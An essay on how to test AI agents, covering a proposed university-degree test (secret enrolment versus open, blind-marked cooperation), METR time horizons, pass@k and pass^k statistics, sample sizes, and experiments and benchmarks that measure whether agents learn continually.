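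Dealing with an adviser lets the agent show initiative. Suppose the university cancels a course that the agent needs for its final project. A capable agent would notice, look for a substitute, and write to the adviser before registration closes. If the adviser wrote first, the tester couldn't tell whether the agent would have acted on its own. Advisers should therefore send the agent only the reminders they send to every student.

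People's time is likely to be the most expensive part of the test. If supervision and marking took ten hours per course, testing one agent on a 40-course degree would take 400 hours. A tester can start with a term of five courses, which would take 50 hours, and include one course with a team project and one with laboratory work. If the agent fails several of these, it isn't ready for the whole degree, and the tester can stop there and save most of the money.

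### Secret enrolment or open cooperation

A tester could enrol an agent secretly, as in Robbins' scenario, or ask a university to take part. The main advantage of secrecy is that teachers and classmates treat the agent like any other student, so nobody helps it out of curiosity or marks it down because they dislike AI.

But a secret test involves people who haven't agreed to it. The tester has to submit a false application and may have to impersonate a student on video. If the agent graduated, the university would have awarded a degree to somebody who doesn't exist. Classmates spend time replying to a machine and might tell it things they wouldn't tell an AI company. The University of Iowa warns that an agent inside a course site can access the grades, forum posts and class roster, and that giving an agent a student's login breaks university policy.

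Secret tests could also hurt other students' prospects. Anna Mills, an English professor who spoke to 404 Media, argues that agents posing as students damage the credibility of online learning. Many people who work full time or have families rely on online courses because they can't attend classes in person.

The results of a secret test would also be hard to trust. Whenever the university asked for a passport or a face on camera, the operator would have to step in, so the agent's success would be partly the operator's. The tester couldn't see how markers reached their grades or rerun a course with another model. If the university discovered the agent in its third term, nobody would know whether it could have passed the remaining terms.

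Not getting caught isn't strong evidence that an agent did good work either. In the New York Times article that The Indian Express republished, teachers said administrators are often reluctant to discipline students, partly because AI detection software makes mistakes. A teacher might therefore suspect that a student is an agent and pass it anyway.

Testing an agent openly, with the university's cooperation, but marking its work blind keeps much of the advantage of secrecy. Teachers and students know that an AI is taking part, and students can choose classes without it. The university removes the names from written work and mixes the agent's work with the students', so that markers don't know whose work they are reading. It also leaves the agent's marks out of any calculation that could affect students' grades.

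Markers may still recognise the agent by its style, as they might have recognised ChatGPT by its jargon in Illinois. After the marking, the tester can ask them to guess which work came from the AI. The blinding worked if they do no better than chance, but if they often guess correctly, their opinions of AI could have affected the marks. The agent is harder to disguise in an oral exam, but examiners could question it and a few students by text, with the same delay before every reply.

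Goertzel's version of the test requires the robot student to get its degree. A cooperating university can instead state whether the agent's grades would have met the degree requirements. This gives readers the same evidence without creating a false credential.

### Students who also use AI

The class average is the obvious comparison for an agent's grades, but students' grades increasingly reflect AI use too. A study of grades in Texas found that the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses exposed to AI. AI may have helped some students learn, so the rise doesn't prove that students were cheating.

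A midterm at Brown University provides more direct evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that the spread of marks convinced the instructor, Roberto Serrano, that something had gone seriously wrong. When the graders put the questions into ChatGPT, it produced a convoluted argument for a problem with a much simpler proof. The same argument appeared in dozens of students' answers. Serrano responded by requiring students to take the final exam in person.

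Students may use AI on unsupervised work, so an agent that matches the class may only be matching other AI. Supervised exams provide a better comparison. For essays and projects, the tester can pay students to do the same assignments under supervision, without AI. Grades from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are cheaper, but they are useful only if the course and its marking have stayed much the same.

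### What a pass would mean

People who graduate have almost certainly learned a lot, because few could have passed the exams on their first day, whereas an agent might be able to. Puthumanaillam told Larson that if ChatGPT scored 90% on homework, it was still scoring 90% or 92% at the end of the semester. After the researchers corrected an answer, it did better on a variation of that question, but it hardly improved overall, so its grade mostly measured what it could already do before the course began.

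Giving the agent each final exam before the course as well as after it would help to separate what the model already knew from what it learned. *StudyBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that fixes the textbooks an agent studies from and uses problems that the model can't yet solve but should be able to solve after studying the books. A university could also add a few courses on research published since the model's training ended.

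An agent that earns a degree may have learned the subjects during the courses or known them already. The difference doesn't matter to a client who needs a set of accounts, but it does to an employer who wants the agent to master an unfamiliar product. The employer needs evidence that the agent can learn, and a degree in subjects it already knew doesn't provide any.

An agent can pass every course in a degree without showing that it can manage the degree. Two agents might earn identical grades in 40 courses. Agent A's operator starts it afresh for each course, logs it in, and tells it what is due each week. Agent B runs from the first term to the last with its own notes and calendar. In its second term, it notices that it will need statistics before it can take machine learning, and changes its plans. Only Agent B has shown that it can keep track of a degree.

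Grades alone wouldn't show this difference, so the tester should also publish the operator's log of hints and restarts, and the number of deadlines the agent met without help. The tester should explain any missed deadlines too, because an agent that asks for an extension two days before an essay is due has handled the problem much better than one that discovers the deadline a week late, even if both get the same grade.

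The rules on failure matter in a test this long because even a small chance of failing each course adds up over 40 courses. Universities usually let students retake some courses, and an agent should get as many retakes as students do, under the same conditions. The tester should report every attempt, because a degree with two retakes is different from one in which the agent took each exam up to 15 times.

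## Measuring task length and reliability

Someone hiring an agent wants to know how long a task it can handle and how often it will fail. METR, which worked on MirrorCode, combines the two in a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

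*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Another, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

The researchers first had skilled professionals do most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. They then ran each agent about eight times on every task and recorded each run as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

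p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how steeply p falls with each doubling of t.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours, and assume a slope of 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the agent's chance is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. The same curve gives these figures for other lengths:

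| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 32 hours | 8% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which p = 0.8. At that length, the part of the exponent after the minus sign equals ln 4, or about 1.39, so the task is 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than two hours, or about 24 minutes long. This is five times shorter than the 50% horizon. The assumed slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

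On this curve, the 99% horizon would be 36 seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Clients therefore can't use published horizons to identify tasks that an agent is almost certain to complete.

The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may take a few minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

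The measured length of a task depends heavily on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues used repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so a two-hour task for a contractor might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better, which is why METR compares its tasks to work by a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

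METR's method also leaves out failed human attempts, although people failed almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because every model does the same tasks, so an error in the estimated task lengths shifts all the horizons in a similar way. The growth rate of horizons is therefore better established than any one model's horizon.

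### Horizons of more than a day

In the original study, OpenAI's o3 had the longest horizon, at 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

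Kinniment and colleagues also conclude that these abilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that finding the 50% point requires tasks on both sides of it, including many that the agent fails. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, the latest models could already do most of them. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the January set. The new tasks raise that limit.

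Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. If a task takes a week, a tester who wants four successful attempts has to pay for at least four weeks of skilled work.

A third difficulty is that much of the work models still do badly can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon calculated only from automatically checkable tasks would miss both weaknesses.

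Even on software tasks, a tenfold increase in time horizon may represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. They point out that the relationship could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than a day, and that results on shorter tasks can't show whether it will.

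### Why freelance projects don't fit the curve

The method depends on longer tasks being harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety checked this on RLI's freelance projects, using the professionals' own working times, and found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased.

Whether agents can complete an RLI project evidently depends more on the kind of work than on how long it takes a person. Some projects, such as transcribing music or testing a game that runs in real time, are quick for a professional but still too hard for agents. Yet current models finish some digital art and programming projects in minutes that take a person hours.

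There are too few results to rule out a small effect of length. The professionals' times are available for about 200 projects. If a tester sorted these into four equal groups by length, Claude Fable 5 would have only about eight successes in each, and a gentle decline could easily go unnoticed. A decline as steep as the one in the worked example would be obvious, because an agent that completed 40% of two-hour projects would complete only 6% of 32-hour ones.

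Length may still matter within one kind of work. A ten-minute animation is probably harder for an agent than a ten-second one, even if both are easier than transcribing a song. The Center for AI Safety's chart combines all kinds of work, so it can't rule this out.

A time horizon therefore applies only to a particular family of tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Nguyen and Fithian also cite earlier studies of video understanding and of a broad range of office tasks, in which how long a task took humans poorly predicted whether AI would succeed.

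The gap can be large even within AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolated 80% horizons with figures from real work at OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long. Extrapolation may account for part of this gap, but Naam attributes it mainly to real work being messier. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes that METR's tasks involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes, and concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

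Witkin is right that a time horizon measured on software tasks can't simply be applied to other jobs, but it is still informative about software. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

Before calculating a horizon, a tester should plot success against task length for each kind of work. If success doesn't clearly fall as tasks get longer, the automation rate is a better summary. If it does, the tester should report the horizon and say which tasks were used and who was timed. A 27-hour horizon on METR's checkable tasks doesn't mean that an agent can do any job that takes a person 27 hours.

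### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent with a 50% success rate might complete half the tasks every time and never complete the others, or it might have an even chance on each task. To find out which, a tester has to run the agent several times on the same task, starting afresh each time.

Researchers summarise such runs with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimates are:

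pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent draws the same floor plan eight times and gets it right six times. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs. Every choice includes at least one success because only two runs failed, so pass@4 is 1. Only 15 choices consist entirely of successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21.

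Raising the success rate to the fourth power instead would give 0.75⁴, or 0.32. Over many repetitions of the experiment, that shortcut overestimates on average, while the formula above doesn't. However, a pass@4 of 1 doesn't guarantee that the agent will succeed within four tries, since eight runs are too few to rule out four failures in a row.

These three imaginary agents all succeed in half of their runs:

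| Agent's results | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, never on the others | 50% | 50% |
| Has an even chance on every task | 94% | 6% |
| Always succeeds on a third, never on a third, has an even chance on the rest | 65% | 35% |

GPT-5 was most like the agent in the last row. Its horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

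Pass@k is the right measure when someone can easily recognise a good result. A programmer with thorough tests can run an agent four times and keep the version that passes. A client who orders floor plans for four flats needs all four to be right, so pass^k is closer to what they care about. Vending-Bench's average over five runs doesn't give either measure, because a good average can include a run that ended in bankruptcy.

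### How failures add up over a degree

METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. By the same reasoning, a degree is 40 shorter tasks if somebody starts the agent afresh for each course, although the agent still has to pass them all.

If an agent passes each course with probability p, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all 40 is p⁴⁰. If it can retake each course once, its chance of passing a given course rises to 1 − (1 − p)², which is 99.75% when p is 95%.

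| Chance of passing each course | All 40 without retakes | All 40 with one retake each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 13% | 90% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 67% |

Allowing a single retake makes an agent with a 95% pass rate about seven times as likely to graduate, so the rules on failure can matter more than a large improvement in the model.

But course results are probably not independent. An agent that can't plan experiments will probably fail every laboratory course, and one that fails statistics may not be allowed to take machine learning. Suppose an agent passes 95% of its 40 courses on average. If it always passes the same 38 and fails the other two, it will never graduate. If it fails only when its calendar stops working, and this makes it fail every course in one degree out of 20, it will graduate 95% of the time. Treating the courses as independent gives a 13% chance of graduating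 in both cases.

Retakes are also less useful if the agent fails for the same reason again. On METR's software tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of sets of repeat runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, with chances of success that depended only on the model and the task's length, this would have happened in about 60% of sets.

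A degree could have the same problem. Suppose half of the 95% agent's failures are bad luck and half are in courses it can never pass. Its chance of graduating with one retake per course is then about 35%, compared with 90% if every failure were bad luck.

An agent can sometimes notice and repair its mistakes during a task. If a floor plan takes 100 steps and the agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, it has a 37% chance of finishing without one. If it catches and repairs 80% of these mistakes before they do any damage, the chance of a correct plan rises to 82%. Making half as many mistakes without repairing any would raise it only to 61%.

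Time horizons seem to have grown partly because models recover better from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that an early version of GPT-4 repeated unsuccessful actions in 12 of 31, while o1, a later model, did so in two of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures. Its failures were also on harder tasks than GPT-4's, so the comparison isn't exact.

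In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord considers whether an agent's success rate has a half-life, as it would if the agent had the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete an eight-hour task only 6% of the time, compared with 23% in the earlier logistic example. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the fraction was between a quarter and a sixth, which means success falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. This may be because agents repair their mistakes or because some long tasks are easy for them.

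A tester can directly measure how well an agent repairs mistakes by planting one. For example, they could give the agent a half-finished floor plan that lists a 7.1-metre wall as 1.7 metres, then ask for the furniture layout without mentioning the error. Repeating this with different mistakes would show how often the agent catches them, which a final pass-or-fail grade can't show.

### What 240 projects can show

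Even a large collection of realistic projects gives an imprecise score. Fable 5 completed 38 of RLI's 240 projects, or 15.8%. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n projects is:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.158 × 0.842 / 240) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 11% to 20%. A formula that works better for small counts gives the range mentioned earlier, 12% to 21%. These intervals account only for chance in which projects ended up in the test and how each run went, not for evaluators' mistakes.

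Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15. The difference is about two percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +7, so GPT-5.5 could still be the better model.

Because both models did the same projects, a more sensitive comparison counts only those that one model completed and the other failed. The evidence for Opus 4.8 would be strongest if it completed all 15 projects that GPT-5.5 completed, plus five more. Even then, if the models were equally good, each of those five would be equally likely to go to either model, and all five would go to the same model one time in 16. If their successes overlapped less, the evidence would be weaker still.

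A tester would need about 2,400 projects per model, about ten times as many as RLI has, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. Somewhat fewer would be enough if the models tend to succeed on the same projects.

### What one completed degree or game can prove

A single success proves that a task is possible under the conditions of the run. One well-documented graduation, for example, would disprove the claim that no AI can finish a degree. But it would be poor evidence of how often the agent would succeed, because even an agent with a 5% chance of graduating will sometimes graduate.

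A degree contains more information than that, because it includes 40 separate results. If an agent passes every course at the first attempt, and the courses are independent, a tester can be 95% confident that its pass rate is at least 93% per course. But an agent with a 93% pass rate would complete all 40 courses only about 5% of the time. The agent's chance of earning a second degree is therefore very uncertain, even though its record shows high reliability in single courses.

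A completed game gives even less evidence of reliability when the player can reload after every mistake. The tester should count the agent's own attempts and also find out how many other people have tried the same thing, since successes are more likely to attract attention than failures. If 20 teams each have a 5% chance of finishing a game, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will.

A single failure is also weak evidence. An agent with a 97% chance of passing each course has about a 70% chance of failing at least one course in a 40-course degree, and reporting that it "failed to graduate" would make it sound much worse than it is.

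### More tasks or more repeats

With a fixed number of runs, a tester can try many tasks once or fewer tasks several times. The standard error of the average success rate is:

√((B + W / k) / m)

Here m is the number of tasks and k is the number of runs on each. B is the variance in success rates between tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Repeating tasks reduces only the part that depends on W, so for a given total number of runs, doing as many tasks as possible once each gives the most precise average.

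An agent like the one in the last row of the pass@4 table has a B of 0.167 and a W of 0.083. With 240 runs, the tester could choose any of these plans:

| Plan | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 240 tasks, one run each | ±6 points |
| 60 tasks, four runs each | ±11 points |
| 30 tasks, eight runs each | ±15 points |

New tasks usually cost more than repeats, because somebody has to prepare them. The best number of runs per task is then roughly:

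k = √((cost of a new task / cost of a run) × (W / B))

If each new task costs $800 to prepare and each run costs $100, including evaluation, the same agent should do each task twice. An existing test has no extra preparation cost, so it is better to run every task once before repeating any.

Some repeats are still necessary to measure consistency. After running all 240 projects once, a tester could choose 30 at random and run each three more times. These 90 extra runs are enough to estimate pass^4.

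A whole degree is too expensive to repeat often, but the same money would pay for eight separate terms of five courses each. It is better to run the separate terms first, because they show how much the agent's results vary between attempts. If the agent passes nearly all of them, a full degree becomes worth paying for, because only a full degree tests whether the agent remembers in its final year what it planned in its first.

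## Measuring whether an agent learns during the test

An agent might remember its plans through a whole degree without getting any better at the work. To find out whether it improves with experience, a tester has to rule out other explanations for a good result.

Suppose an agent draws floor plans for a firm of architects. On Monday the firm tells it to measure to the plaster instead of the brickwork, and on Thursday it does so without a reminder. There are four possible reasons:

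| Why the agent gets it right on Thursday | How to rule this out |
|---|---|
| The model knew the convention from its training | Use a rule that the tester invented, or material newer than the training data |
| Monday's message is still in the context | Start a new session |
| The agent saved a note and reread it | Delete the saved files |
| Further training changed the model's weights | Go back to the original copy of the model |

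The context is the text and images that a model uses to produce its next output. Weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.

Many scaffolds compact earlier context into a summary, so a tester who wants to remove the context has to remove the summary too. Some products also save notes about their users automatically, and starting a new session doesn't delete them.

### What counts as continual learning

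Most agents today run on models with frozen weights, so they can learn only through their context and notes. Authors disagree about whether this counts as continual learning.

The term used to refer mainly to changes in weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces it to research from 1989, which found that training a neural network on new tasks could overwrite what it had learned from earlier ones. Much of the later work tried to prevent this. But *Continual Learning Exam* itself uses a broader definition:

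(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is what the scaffold stores, such as notes and saved procedures, e is the agent's experience, and U is the process that updates the agent. A change to θ, s or both counts as learning if the agent's later work improves and it keeps its useful earlier abilities.

*CLIN* (2023) had already described an agent with frozen weights as continually learning. The agent kept a memory of its attempts at tasks in a simulated science world, such as growing a plant. This memory raised its score by 13 points on new kinds of task that it had not yet practised. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) accepts any method of learning, including leaving the whole history in the context.

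Others think changes to the weights are essential. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models to people with amnesia, because they lose whatever they learn in a conversation when it ends. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the AI researchers Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations of the world.

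If continual learning means improving through experience and keeping the improvement, it should include saved notes but not lessons lost when the session ends. A tester can avoid most of the disagreement about the definition by stating exactly what the agent kept between tasks.

Agents whose weights do change are harder to test. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a talk by the AI researcher Stephanie Chan, points out that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that stays the same. A tester should save a copy of the model at each stage and rerun some old tasks on each copy, because the earlier scores may no longer apply.

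*A Definition of AGI* scores models on ten abilities worth ten points each, and counts long-term memory storage separately from working memory. The storage tasks include remembering the gist of a story, repeating a sequence exactly after a delay, and following somebody's corrections over time without reminders, as in the plaster example. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storage, although they scored two and four respectively for working memory.

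Current agents may do better than GPT-5, and an agent that saves files might pass several of these tasks without any change to its model. Anyone repeating the assessment should therefore report scores with and without saved files.

### Five experiments

A before-and-after test needs material that the model can't have seen in training, such as the manual for a program released last month. The tester writes two equally difficult exams and gives the agent one. The agent then studies the manual for a fixed time and takes the other exam in a new session, with whatever notes the rules allow. Half the runs use the exams in the opposite order. Another copy of the agent takes both exams without studying. The agent has learned if its score rises by more than the copy's. If the agent does very well on the first exam, the material wasn't new enough or the agent could work out the answers without the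 manual.

To compare agents that start at different levels, the tester can divide each agent's gain by the largest gain it could have made. An agent that goes from 40% to 70% has made half of the possible 60-point gain. Asawa and colleagues use a version of this measure, and research on physics teaching used a similar one earlier.

Another way to test for learning is to wipe the agent's memory. The tester runs the same agent, with the same version of the model, through the same series of tasks twice. One run keeps everything, and the other deletes the conversation and files before each task. The gain on each task is the score with memory minus the score without it. The gain should be close to zero on the first task, when neither run has any experience to use. A consistent gain on later tasks counts as learning.

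Later tasks may happen to be easier, so the tester should also shuffle the order. If the agent is learning, its score, averaged over many random orders, will rise from the start of the series to the end. When some tasks depend on others, the tester can group them and shuffle the groups.

A tester can also teach a skill and then set a task that needs it. In some runs of *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), agents complete two basic tasks before attempting an advanced one that builds on them. In other runs, they go straight to the advanced task. A third group that practises two unrelated tasks would be a useful addition. If the agents that practised the basic tasks do better than both other groups, they have learned the skill, since general practice can't explain that result.

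To test retention, the tester teaches the agent a rule, gives it enough unrelated work to push the lesson out of its context, and then tests the agent on the rule again. The amount of work in between matters more than the time, because an idle week makes little difference to an agent with frozen weights. The agent has retained the lesson if it still does better than a copy that was never taught the rule.

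An agent also has to notice when a lesson no longer applies. In one of Asawa and colleagues' tasks, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure names and inconsistent price formats, and scores more for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format. An agent that keeps using the old names has failed to update what it learned earlier.

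### A worked example

Suppose the firm of architects has ten unwritten rules and corrects the agent after every plan. A tester has the agent draw 20 plans in a fixed order, and repeats this many times under each of four conditions. These invented figures give the average share of the rules that the agent follows:

| Condition | Plans 1–5 | Plans 16–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its conversation and notes | 45% | 80% |
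| New session for each plan, keeps its notes | 44% | 70% |
| New session for each plan, gets notes about another firm | 40% | 48% |
| New session for each plan, no notes | 40% | 50% |

The agent that keeps everything improves by 35 points, but the agent with no memory also improves by ten, so the later plans must be easier. On the last five plans, the first agent scores 80 and the second scores 50, so experience adds 30 points, which is 60% of the possible gain. Notes alone provide 20 of these points, and keeping the conversation adds the other ten. Notes about another firm don't help, so the agent must be benefiting from what its own notes contain.

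The model's weights did not change in any of these runs. To test whether further training on the corrections taught the model anything, the tester would run the original and retrained models under the last condition, with no conversation or notes.

### EdgeBench: learning within one long task

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures how much agents improve while working on a single problem. Its 134 tasks cover science and machine learning, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Agents get at least 12 hours per task, and human experts' recorded effort averages 57.2 hours.

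The agent gets two kinds of feedback. It can run tests or simulations in its own workspace at any time. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which checks the work against hidden cases or criteria and returns a score, verdict or diagnosis. In many of the professional tasks, the feedback resembles a client's comments over several rounds of review.

Software also scores the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the results. The researchers then plot the best score so far against time. Averaged over all the tasks, the curves for five models closely fit this formula:

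S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when it reaches half of S_max, and β controls how steeply it rises. The formula, fitted to the first 6.5 hours of each curve, predicted the rest with a typical error of less than one point. Other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, so the evidence for this particular one is weak. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, scoring 39.0 out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after 12.

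An agent's best score so far would rise with more attempts even if it learned nothing, so a rising curve doesn't show that it is learning. To check for learning, the researchers ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks for 12 hours each, once as a continuous run and once as six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of the six shorter runs scored 36.1.

This is good evidence that the agent benefits from its earlier work, but the benefit may not come from lessons it learned. The continuous agent also keeps its half-finished program or proof, which is a big advantage on a task that takes an expert days. A tester could separate the two effects by adding a third group, in which a fresh agent takes over the unfinished work every two hours without the earlier conversation or notes.

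The researchers also compared how quickly different models improve. They chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored similarly, at around seven points, and measured how much the scores rose over two hours. This gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and overall it doubled roughly every three months. Because the starting scores were similar, prior knowledge is less likely to explain the difference, but a model that knows more about a subject may still make better use of the same feedback.

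Even successful runs include many failed attempts. On a task to reproduce the analysis of a gravitational-wave signal, a GPT-5.5 agent raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 in 12 hours. It submitted 224 versions, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points.

### Learning from one task to the next

EdgeBench starts the agent afresh on each task, and ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within one game, so neither shows whether what an agent learns on one task helps it with the next. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with linked tasks involving databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs (networks of connected facts). Before each task, the researchers put some of the agent's recent successful attempts into its context.

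Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, solved 19% of the database tasks with no examples, 73% with four examples of past successes and 78% with 64. On operating-system tasks, it went from 43% to 50% with four or 16 examples, then fell to 42% with 32. Qwen2.5 32B solved 82% of the database tasks with no examples and did worse with them. Wrong answer formats were a common cause of failure, so part of the small model's gain may have come from seeing the required format, which would be useful at work but is much less than learning a trade.

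Continual Learning Bench tested stronger models in six areas, including software, disease forecasting and poker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, making 25.4% of the possible gain with its full history in the context. It made only 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, cost the most and reached 8.6% with GPT-5.4. Specialised memory doesn't always lower the score, though. With GPT-5.4, another memory system, Mem0, did about as well as the full history.

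Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. They compared agents that kept their conversation and files with copies that started afresh each time. The search score in this table is the average, over the whole 30 minutes, of the best score so far, so it rewards finding good solutions early:

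| Agent | Gain in search score | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience mostly helped agents produce a working solution sooner. A quarter of the way through, the agents with memory led by 24 points on average, but by the deadline the lead was only 1.2. Judged only by their final scores, most of the agents would appear to have learned almost nothing. Most of these comparisons used a single pair of runs, so small differences between agents could be luck.

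Qin and colleagues also tested the effect of notes alone, using a series of energy-forecasting problems. Agents got notes from earlier problems in the series, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. Relevant notes gave three of the four models a better first solution than unrelated ones did, but lowered their search scores. In some runs, an agent followed an old lesson too closely. One kept using a weaker type of forecasting model because its notes were so specific.

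A long series of linked tasks can't show learning without a comparison of this kind. Continual Learning Exam has 120 series of five professional assignments, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. In one series, the agent lists the bug fixes that affect a company's chips and needs that list for later assignments. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of all assignments when it could revise failed work once.

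The agent reached five levels, with success rates, in order, of 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. The rates don't clearly rise, but later levels have longer checklists, so the agent may have been learning while the work got harder. The paper acknowledges that measuring the effect of retained knowledge would require a run that resets the agent before each series.

Several other tests, including StuLife, use a sequence of tasks. *MetaClaw* (2026) spreads 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. *ContinualSkillBench* found that doing linked tasks in order generally helped, though how much varied widely by model and subject. *AgentCL* argues that many such sequences are built without analysing how the tasks are related, which makes it hard to tell what an agent has learned and reused. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to solve a related problem in *MemGym* by scoring memory separately from reasoning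 and tool use.

### Whether notes are enough

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called continual learning a huge bottleneck. In a summary quoted by Mowshowitz in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel argues that large companies avoid AI because they find it hard to get normal, humanlike work out of models that lack some basic abilities, not because their managers are old-fashioned. On this view, an agent with frozen weights stays a newcomer, however clever it is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel about the problem.

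Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress. Mowshowitz is also less sceptical than Patel. People who think notes and long contexts are enough can point out that an agent, unlike a new employee, can read every plan a firm has drawn, and every correction, before it starts work.

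*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* doubts that a larger context can replace real learning. It argues that a model can use its context to choose between ideas it can already form, but that more text won't help if the right idea isn't among them. The objection applies more strongly to a scientist developing a new field than to an agent learning a firm's drawing rules, most of which somebody could write on a page.

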